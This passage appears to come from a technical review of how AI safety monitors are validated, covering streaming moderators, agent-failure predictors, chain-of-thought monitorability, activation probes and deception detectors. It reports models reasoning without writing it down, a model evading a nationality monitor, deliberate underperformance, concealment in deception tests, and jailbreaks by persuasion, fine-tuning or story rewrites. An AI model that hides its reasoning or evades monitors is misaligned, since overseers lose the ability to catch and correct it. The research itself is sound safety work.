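*Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing neurons erases memorised images from a model. With the original captions, 98% of the whole-image cases produced a copy in at least one of ten attempts before any neurons were removed. This fell to 20% after removing the neurons that NeMo identified, and to zero after another pruning method. With other inputs, nearly all the images came back after NeMo and most came back after the other method. The same test did not produce images that the model had not memorised,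 so the inputs were not just forcing the model to draw whatever the researchers wanted.

The study also found little sign that each image is stored in a fixed location in the network. Different inputs that led to the same image produced internal activity about as varied as inputs for different images, and the two pruning methods often identified different parts of the network as responsible. Retraining the whole model worked much better than pruning, leaving only 2% of the images recoverable in the same test.

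Y therefore needs a more exact definition than "copying". A developer who says a model has stopped copying an image might mean that a known caption no longer produces it, or that no input does. The first is much easier to achieve, and the tests that lowered the signal measured only the first.

A model may also retain images that it rarely generates. López Amado and colleagues trained small models on photographs and a few added images, then drew 100,000 samples from each model. They set their method to flag 5% of similar images that were not in the training data. It flagged between 22% and 88% of the added images that never appeared in the samples, depending on how unusual the images were.

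### Whole images, parts and styles

The evidence is strongest for whole-image copies, because several groups have tested the signal on them and it is fairly clear which finished images to label as close matches to a training image. Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, since researchers have few lists of known copies for newer models.

The signal also detects many partial copies, but it tends to be weaker for them. *From Modes to Memories* reports near-perfect detection of template copies, though from only 24 examples. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) finds that existing detection and mitigation methods do worse when only part of an image is copied, and improves them by focusing on the copied region. In Jeon and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, that refinement raised the true positive rate only from 94.8%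 to 95.0%, but their prompts mixed whole and partial copies, which could hide a larger gain on partial copies.

SSCD can miss partial copying, which makes evidence about reducing it harder to interpret. Joo and colleagues also counted template matches in another image generator, DeepFloyd IF. Their attention method reduced the number of matches from 56 to 29 of 144 images. This shows that the method can reduce partial copying, but not that a fall in the signal would have predicted the reduction.

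None of these results validates the signal for detecting imitation of an artist's style. Webster's categories do not include images that imitate an artist without reproducing a particular work. A prompt that names an artist can produce many different pictures, so there is little reason to expect an unusually strong signal even when the imitation is close.

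## Judging a response or an agent's run before it ends

Unlike a copied image, an unfinished answer has no original to compare it with. An evaluator can instead have the model finish the answer many times, as in the restart experiments on images, and count how often the result is harmful.

### Resuming an unfinished text

Let h be a partial trajectory, such as half an answer or an agent's first ten actions. Its risk is the share of harmful outcomes when generation resumes from h again and again:

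r(h) = P(Y = 1 | h)

Suppose an evaluator resumes an answer 20 times and 3 of the endings are harmful. The estimated risk is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 5% to 36%. A margin of 5 percentage points either way would take about 200 resumptions. Small risks are easy to miss. If the true risk is 1%, 20 resumptions will produce no harmful ending 82% of the time.

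The risk at any point is the average of the risks one token later, weighted by how likely the model is to choose each token w:

r(h) = Σ_w P(w | h) · r(h + w)

The risk of a single answer can jump up or down as it is generated, but the average over many answers stays level from the first token to the last, provided finished answers are still counted, as 0 if safe and 1 if harmful. If a monitor's average score climbs steadily as answers get longer, it is measuring something other than risk, possibly length.

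If Y covers both the reasoning and the answer, the risk reaches 100% and stays there once harmful instructions appear in either. The risk may stay low despite harmful instructions in the reasoning if Y covers only the answer. Resuming an agent's run also requires restoring the files, web pages and messages the agent was working with, so evaluators need a sandbox where they can rebuild that state.

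### Predicting the answer from unfinished reasoning

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* compared predictors that read the text of the reasoning with a linear probe on the model's activations. It generated only one answer (a single resumption) after each cut in the reasoning, so it did not estimate r(h). The table gives F1 scores on three sets of harmful requests for s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model, with safe answers (refusals) as the positive class. The last row is calculated from the share of answers that were safe.

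| Predictor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 69 | 71 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the text | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Each benchmark's harm classifier, reading the text | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the text | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| Calling every answer safe | 43 | 39 | 50 |

GPT-4.1-nano did only 5 to 12 points better than calling every answer safe. The reasoning text often misled it because some models called a request illegal and then fulfilled it. Seven computer science students who judged 60 cases did no better, and a probe trained on 100 examples outperformed them. Students who had studied those labelled examples did worse than students who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as length.

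The probe's advantage depends partly on the measure. F1 describes performance at a single threshold. By area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, the best text classifier slightly beat the probe on one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (53.2 against 52.7) and clearly beat it on another (61.1 against 54.2). Also, since refusals are the positive class, an F1 of 69 does not measure the share of harmful answers the probe would catch.

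The probe's F1 rose roughly linearly as the model reasoned, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The researchers judge that a monitor needs to see about half the reasoning to be reliable. When they trained probes to predict an answer 50 sentences ahead, F1 was between 50 and 60 after 30 to 40 sentences, but only 35 to 40 after five or fewer.

Surprisingly, a probe trained only on complete reasoning predicted distant answers better than the probes trained to predict them. The researchers infer that whether a model refuses may be largely determined early in its reasoning. One answer per cut can't show whether the outcome was already settled, but resuming many times from the same cut could. If the inference is right, the risk after 20 sentences would usually be close to 0 or 100%.

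All these results concern one behaviour, refusing harmful requests, in open models whose developers had trained them on reasoning problems without further safety training.

### Moderating text as it streams

A moderator that checks streamed text needs labels for unfinished responses, but most safety datasets label only complete ones. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard* that a label for the whole response does not show where the harm begins.

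Developers have tried several ways to solve this. Some copy the final label onto every prefix (the text up to a given point). Others mark the point at which the response becomes harmful and train the moderator to recognise it, as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream does. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) estimates r(h) directly. To train its moderator, StreamGuard, four language models each completed every prefix four times. A separate safety model scored the 16 completions, and the average score became the training target.

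A judgment of whether a partial response is already harmful can differ from a forecast of whether the finished response will be, and both can be correct. For example, if a response stops mid-sentence after introducing instructions for building a bomb but before giving any, the text so far is harmless, but the risk that the finished response will be harmful is high.

Kavumba and colleagues somewhat overstate their objection that copied labels mark an opening such as "The" as unsafe whenever the response later turns harmful. A copied label is equivalent to the label from a single completion of that opening. Averaged across many responses that begin the same way, copied labels estimate the opening's risk, provided the training responses resemble those the service will produce. Sampling sixteen completions from each opening mainly reduces the noise.

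StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, and missed 4.9% altogether. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% by then and missed 7.9%. On harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones, the two had almost the same false positive rate, about 4.5%. But in 91% of the unsafe responses the harm began in the first sentence, so the test shows that StreamGuard recognises harm promptly and gives little evidence that it can foresee harm several paragraphs ahead.

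The results also depended on which model wrote the completions. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of unsafe responses in time when Llama 3 8B wrote all the completions, but only 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did. The risk of a partial answer depends on the model that will finish it. Kavumba and colleagues mixed four models to reduce the influence of any one model's habits, but an average can be wrong for every model in the mixture. For example, if one model would finish a given prefix harmfully 5% of the time and another 45%, a target of 25% would be wrong for both.

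Researchers also disagree about how often to check. *ADTGuard* checks every token before release, so users see only text the moderator has cleared. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences instead, arguing that single tokens carry too little meaning, which makes verdicts unstable and false alarms frequent. StreamGuard scores every token but acts only after two unsafe verdicts in a row.

### A hard task or a failing run

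Agents can work for a long time on one task, so stopping a bad run early could save more computation than cutting off a bad answer. Recent studies mostly try to predict task failure, which benchmarks can score automatically, rather than harm. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes that predict failure from the first round of interaction. A series of early checks based on these probes saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check, with a target of letting 90% of successful runs finish.

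A high score on such a test can be misleading. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one, it would rank 81 correctly and 1 wrongly, and the other 18 would be ties, which count as half. Its AUC would therefore be 0.90, although it could not tell which attempts at either task will fail.

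The same thing happens at scale because nearly all the pairs come from different tasks or different agents. If w is the share of pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task, then

pooled AUC = w · (AUC within a task) + (1 − w) · (AUC between tasks or agents)

In the collections where the researchers calculated w, it never exceeded 0.16%. The table shows their results for about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models.

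| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUC | AUC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the task's failure rate for that model | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The improvement over time may partly reflect which runs remained, since fewer than half lasted 20 turns. In 67,000 runs by a newer model, Qwen3-Coder, the AUC within a task stayed at about 0.50 throughout the first 20 turns. Early monitors from other research groups and probes on the agents' activations also did little better than chance within a task. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only when the AUC within a task reached 0.84 to 0.93.

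These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Ruan and colleagues. Abandoning hopeless tasks saves computation even if the probe cannot distinguish one attempt from another. Their agents also worked in different environments, where failure may show sooner.

The same problem can affect safety monitors. Some requests are much more likely than others to lead to harmful answers, and both the reasoning probe and StreamGuard were tested on sets of different prompts. A monitor that only recognises dangerous requests could score well on such a test. It would be good enough for deciding which requests to refuse, but not which runs to stop. It also couldn't show whether a safety fine-tune had worked, because it would give each request the same score before and after the change.

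Signals from within a run may also arrive too late. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked the confidence of agents doing long research tasks. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the run, confidence at the last step was 15 percentage points higher in runs that ended correctly and 6 points lower in runs that did not. Agents often change course midway, so their confidence at that stage is less closely tied to the outcome. Confidence was much better at detecting failure at the end of a run than at predicting it earlier.

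Acting on an accurate prediction may not help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study by Vasudev and colleagues in which a model predicted failures well in stored runs but lowered the success rate when it could intervene, because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

### Labels for single steps

To know when a run went wrong, an evaluator needs a label for each step. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses the first critical error that the agent never corrects to separate sound early stretches of a run from stretches already heading toward failure. The accuracy of this separation depends on identifying that error correctly.

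Mathematics provides more data on this problem. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the result. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps. To avoid that expense, later researchers had a model finish the solution from each step and checked whether the completions reached the right answer.

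Under one common rule, a step passes if at least one of eight completions succeeds. A step with a 10% chance of leading to the right answer therefore passes 57% of the time. With 64 completions it would pass 99.9% of the time, so the label depends on how many completions are sampled.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, tested such labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Models trained on them were worse at finding the wrong step than models trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. Human labels worked best, despite being fewer. Completions from a wrong step may still succeed, because a model can recover from a mistake or reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Completions from a correct step may also fail if the problem is very hard. The researchers got better results by keeping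 only the examples where the completions and the judge agreed on where the error was.

Resumption failed there because the researchers wanted to know whether a step was correct, and completions measure only how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. Completions do measure how likely a partial response is to end in harm, subject to sampling error.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used resumption to check language-model judges. They rebuilt intermediate states from 107 failed runs by two coding agents, restarted the agents from those states, and estimated the chance of success at each step. Four leading language models judged where each run had first gone wrong. The estimated chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps they named, and only 7 of 188 answers identified the decisive step. Judges from different model families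 agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases, and the newest judges found mistakes in almost every successful run they examined.

Some of these labels may be more accurate than the resumption results suggest. If a run is already almost certain to fail, a real mistake cannot lower its chances much further. Small changes are also hard to detect. With 20 resumptions at each of two neighbouring steps, even a fall in the success rate from 35% to 15% would be within the margin of error. But the low agreement between judges does not depend on resumption, and it suggests that a monitor trained on one judge's labels would partly learn that judge's habits.

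### Language models that generate by diffusion

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks instead of writing one token after another. At each step it predicts a word for every blank, usually keeps the most probable predictions, and leaves the rest blank for the next step. Halfway through, an evaluator can read a complete draft, much like the clean-image estimate for a picture. The draft has a similar weakness, because the model predicts the missing words separately, and words that are each likely may not belong together.

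Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* that answers often settle early. In the most favourable settings, half the usual number of steps was enough to produce the correct answer in 97% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 99% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, described the opposite pattern, in which a correct answer appears partway through and later steps overwrite it. They trained a model with rewards for correct answers and for drafts that keep the same meaning from step to step. Accuracy rose by 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K, 4.3 on MATH500 (harder mathematics problems), 6.6 on SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and 25.3 on Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). Rewarding correct answers probably accounts for some of these gains, so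 they do not measure how often answers were overwritten.

The two findings are compatible if most answers settle early and a minority change, and if the size of that minority depends on the task. An MMLU answer is a single letter, while a Countdown solution fails if one number is wrong. Neither study measured safety, and a harmful response is usually much longer than either kind of answer. An evaluator who wanted to check drafts at the halfway point would need to count how many changed from harmful to harmless by the end, and how many changed the other way.

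### When models reason less visibly

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can work only if the reasoning reveals what the model is going to do. Models that solve hard problems by writing out their working give a monitor a lot to read. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning worked better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But models may not always need to write so much. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

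In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their written reasoning showed, and that more training after the initial stage made them worse at it. This was reassuring because it suggested that models could not easily hide their reasoning from a monitor. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It also found that models with better initial training, as measured by how well they predict text, can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link between initial training and unwritten reasoning.

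OpenAI calls both abilities "imperfect proxies" for how easy a model is to monitor. A model that can solve problems silently may still write out its reasoning most of the time. Even so, the company expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its tests of models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One measure is the hardest mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model had solved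 problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

A monitor can therefore lose its validity even if nobody changes it. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful runs when the reasoning reveals the harm and 10% when it does not. If the reasoning reveals the harm in 95% of harmful runs, the monitor catches 86% of them. If the next model's reasoning reveals it in only 60%, the monitor catches 58%. Alarms for harmful runs fall by about a third even if the new model does just as much harm. The new model may also differ from the old one in its data, architecture and training at the same time. Evidence from the old model is then an uncertain guide to the new one, as evidence from statins was for torcetrapib.

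Training might also strengthen the link between reasoning and output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The reward does not involve a monitor, so the model has no direct incentive to learn to satisfy one. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing. In models without that problem, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. A developer who used it would still have to remeasure the monitor's error rates, because the training changes how the reasoning relates to the response.

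## Reading safety from a model's early layers

Anthropic's interpretability team now considers it more urgent to monitor activations directly, partly because visible reasoning is declining (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A probe is one of the simplest ways to do this, and it often produces its reading before the model starts its answer. Most safety probes use a layer near the middle of the network.

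### Building a probe

Researchers start with a set of labelled texts, run each one through the model, and save the activations at one layer. For each token these form a list of numbers, x. A logistic regression turns the list into a score s and a probability p:

s = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The vector w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model, so that p is high for texts labelled 1 and low for texts labelled 0. If there were only two activations, with x = (1.2, 0.4), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the score would be 1.5 and p would be 82%. Real models have thousands of activations per token. To get one verdict for a whole text, researchers average over the tokens or use a single token, such as the marker that ends the model's turn.

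The last step is to set a threshold, which requires deciding which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error on a separate set of prompts. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity.

### What the label refers to

A probe can only stand in for whatever its labels describe, and safety probes use several kinds of label.

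| Type of probe | What the label records | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious-prompt probe | Whether the prompt is a harmful request | The user wants something harmful |
| Instruction-pair deception probe | Whether the model had instructions to be honest or deceptive | The model intends to deceive |
| Truth probe | Whether a statement is true or false | The statement is false |

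An instruction-pair probe has the label furthest from the output. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the same opening, such as "The blue whale is the...". They leave out the last five tokens of the sentence, so the probe's training data doesn't show whether the statement turns out to be true. The probe can only learn to distinguish the two instructions. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the difference as intent, but the model never chose to deceive anyone, because the researchers wrote both the instruction and the sentence.

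A probe trained on prompt labels can help a service decide which requests to block. But like any monitor that only recognises dangerous requests, it cannot show whether fine-tuning has made the model safer.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain information related to the label, but not that the later layers use it. Activations preserve much about the input, including its topic, wording and style, and a probe can pick up any of these. Its reading may then be off the causal path, like the CD4 count in pregnant women with HIV.

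Researchers can use control tasks to check how much a probe could achieve by memorising. A linear probe with d weights and a constant can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 examples, provided the examples are in general position. With 200 examples and thousands of activations, a probe can therefore reach perfect training accuracy whatever the labels are. Accuracy on new examples is better evidence, but new examples often share topics with the training examples. In a control task, researchers give each topic an arbitrary label. For example, questions about locks and medicine might get a 1, and questions about chemistry and tax a 0. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new questions about the same topics. If the probe scores 97% on harmfulness and 93% on the arbitrary labels, it may be relying mostly on topic to predict harmfulness. A larger gap would be better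 evidence that the probe detects harmfulness itself, but it would not show that the model uses that information.

To test whether the model uses it, researchers can remove the information and see whether the behaviour changes. If w has length 1, they replace the activations with

x′ = x − (w · x) w

and let the later layers continue from x′. The probe now gives every input the same score. If the model still refuses the same requests, it did not need that direction to decide. But the information may also exist elsewhere. Suppose that harmful prompts average (2, 2) on two activations, that harmless ones average (0, 0), and that the probe reads only the first activation. After removal the averages are (0, 2) and (0, 0), so a second probe could still tell them apart. Researchers can repeat the removal until no linear probe does better than guessing. If the behaviour does change, they need to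 compare the result with removing random directions, because any damage to the activations may change what the model writes.

Activation patching instead moves information from one run to another. Take a harmful request that the model refuses 90% of the time, and a harmless one with almost the same wording that it refuses 5% of the time. Researchers run the harmless request but replace its activations at one layer and token with those from the harmful request. If the refusal rate rises to 73%, the swap has carried over (73 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 80% of the difference. This shows that something in those activations influences refusal. To find out whether it is what the probe reads, researchers can swap only the part along w:

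x′ = x + (w · x_harmful − w · x) w

If this carries over only 10% of the difference, the later layers are mostly responding to something else.

A probe that passes these tests on one version of the model may not pass them on another, because fine-tuning can change how the later layers respond to the same activations.

### What the later layers can still change

In the usual design for language models, each layer adds its result to the activations it receives. If x_ℓ is the list of activations after layer ℓ, and Δₖ is what layer k adds, the activations after the last layer, L, are

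x_L = x_ℓ + Δ_(ℓ+1) + … + Δ_L

The model's final step converts x_L into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to x_ℓ instead, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional output at every layer, much as the clean-image estimate gives a provisional picture at every denoising step.

Suppose v is the direction the final step uses to distinguish "Sorry" from "Sure", and v · x equals 1.5 after layer 20. If these were the only two possible words, the provisional probability of "Sorry" would be 82%, and an evaluator who stopped there would expect a refusal. If the later layers together lower v · x by 4, to −2.5, the probability falls to 8%. This example leaves out a rescaling that most models apply before the final step.

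The logit lens often gives nonsense at early layers, which may represent information in a different form from the last layer. A variant, the tuned lens, fits a separate linear map for each layer to predict the final output. This makes early readings more accurate, but a fitted map can exploit correlations just as a probe can. Both methods predict only the next token, and an answer that opens with "Sorry" may still give harmful instructions later.

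Fine-tuning provides an extreme case, because developers sometimes train only a model's later layers. For any given prompt, the activations at the earlier layers are then exactly what they were before. Every probe that reads those activations therefore gives the same score, even if the model has gone from refusing every harmful request to fulfilling every one.

### Judging a request and refusing it

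Something similar can happen when fine-tuning is allowed to change the whole model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed text that follows it and marks the start of the model's turn. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model's response was wrong, while those at the end of the fixed text clustered by whether the model would refuse.

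The researchers then tested the two signals by steering, which means changing the model's activations directly. When they added the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests to the activations for a harmless request, the model refused it. Steering along the direction associated with refusal had the same effect, so this result alone could not distinguish the two signals.

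To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". In a discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by prompting words associated with refusal.

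Zhao and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. These models accepted requests they had previously refused, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. A detector based on the signal should therefore keep working after such an attack, which would help a service block harmful requests. But a developer who used the same detector to compare the original and fine-tuned models would see about as many flags for both and might conclude that they were equally safe.

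The detector caught 75% of harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, a small open model. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8% of them. Every request was harmful, so the test did not measure false alarms.

A model may also retain dangerous knowledge that it no longer reveals. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous facts, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. A probe for such knowledge might therefore give the same reading before and after unlearning.

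### Words that usually accompany harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained simple classifiers on activations to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. On new prompts from the same collections, accuracy was almost always above 98%. On prompts from other collections, the classifiers missed most of the harmful requests. Those trained on the BeaverTailsEval collection caught 10% to 31% of the requests in the HarmBench collection, and those trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught 0% to 8%.

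For six of the seven models, the classifiers trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of the harmless ones in a collection called Dolly. A badly placed threshold alone could cause a low detection rate, but not this reversal. If the scores ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, the classifiers would flag at least as large a share of the harmful prompts at any threshold.

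To test what the classifiers had learned, the researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt but keep its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained with harmless prompts from the Alpaca collection still flagged 74 to 79% of the sanitised prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The share fell to between 0 and 17% when GPT-4o reworded the sanitised prompts to remove the original phrasing. The classifiers also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

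Their results by layer point the same way. The table gives the range across three models, with AdvBench as the unfamiliar test.

| Layer | Accuracy on familiar collections | Share of AdvBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.2–97.9% | 23.3–32.5% |
| Middle | 99.6–99.9% | 31.7–46.0% |
| Last | 99.5–99.6% | 34.2–43.4% |

Accuracy was already at least 94% at the first layer, which has done very little processing. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using the language model, usually exceeded 95%, so the collections evidently differ in easily detected wording. When the researchers asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models recognised between 96.5% and 99.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could therefore identify harmful requests, but the classifiers had learned the easier differences in wording.

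Wang and colleagues' training data let a probe succeed by recognising style, so their evidence supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that the problem is inherent to probing. Kramár and colleagues' training data included harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, and the probe they selected flagged only 6.7% of such questions in a later test.

### Detecting deception

The instruction-pair probe from 2025 looked very promising at first. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUC was above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on an evaluation. They applied the same method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and trained probes with other pairs of instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table shows some of the AUCs; random guessing would give 0.5.

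| Test | Standard instructions | Best specialised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone of a falsehood when told to | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column overstates the probes' performance because the researchers picked the best probe for each test after seeing the results. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.05 too high on average. The bias is probably smaller here because the probes' errors on the same test tend to be correlated. A single probe chosen in advance, using separate examples, averaged only 0.721.

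Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers accounted for 3%. Using a different layer is therefore unlikely to fix a probe that has learned the wrong distinction. Probes trained and tested on examples from the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests, the same pattern Wang and colleagues found for malicious prompts.

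von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what such probes respond to. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones quite well. But each true answer followed the assistant's instructions and each false one followed the role's, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instructions. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role-play instructions.

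In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, for example, and the probe had to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe's training data contrasted | Different instructions | Same instructions | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
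| Honest and deceptive characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two rows replicate probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. An AUC of 0.170 means the probe usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful when that answer followed the formatting rule. Obedience and honesty normally go together in a model's training, and most of these probes had apparently learned to detect obedience.

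The last row shows results for a probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. Its training data included cases in which the system prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, so the model disobeyed by answering truthfully. The probe's perfect score on the formatting test is therefore unsurprising. Its success on the role-play answers is better evidence, since it was not trained on them. There may be other misleading cues that nobody has tested. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but its AUC on role-play answers with the same instructions was only 0.171.

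### When nobody knows the right label

Whether these probes were wrong depends on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. By this definition, a model playing a medieval physician lies whenever it stays in character. The definition suits a service meant to catch falsehoods whatever their cause, but not one meant to detect an intention to mislead.

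Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. They discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been concealing its reasons or acquired a habit of describing some applicants harshly. The output is the same in either case, though Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely.

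A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts its usual one may be honest in context. Training a model to lie does not solve the problem, because the model may not hold the beliefs it is supposed to be lying about. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) presents further evidence of this.

When labels are disputed, a high AUC shows that the probe agrees with the researchers' definition, and a low AUC may be due to a bad probe or a bad label. Prompt probes have less of this problem because experts can read a request and judge whether it seeks help with an attack.

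### Probes in production

Google has deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the public versions of Gemini. The experiments behind these probes show how a good probe can fail when people use a model differently. The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, which dilutes a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose harmful tokens score 4 and all others score −1. If 50 tokens in a prompt of 100 are harmful, the average is 1.5. If the same 50 appear in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9997.

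Taking the highest score instead avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger an alarm 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The long prompts in their tests consisted mostly of computer code.

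| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

On the researchers' weighted measure of error, the preferred probe scored 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.0%. Both figures are lower than they might be because the measure gives so much weight to false alarms in ordinary traffic. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks by rewriting them as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. This was the only set of attacks for which the researchers checked that the model's responses were harmful.

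Kramár and colleagues also used a probe to decide only the clear cases and passed the other prompts, about 8%, to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. This is a good use for a probe, because the probe only has to rank one model's prompts well enough to pick out the doubtful ones. Collecting labels to train a probe also seems worthwhile. Shone and Dunlap used single neurons as detectors, which requires no training, but these usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did.

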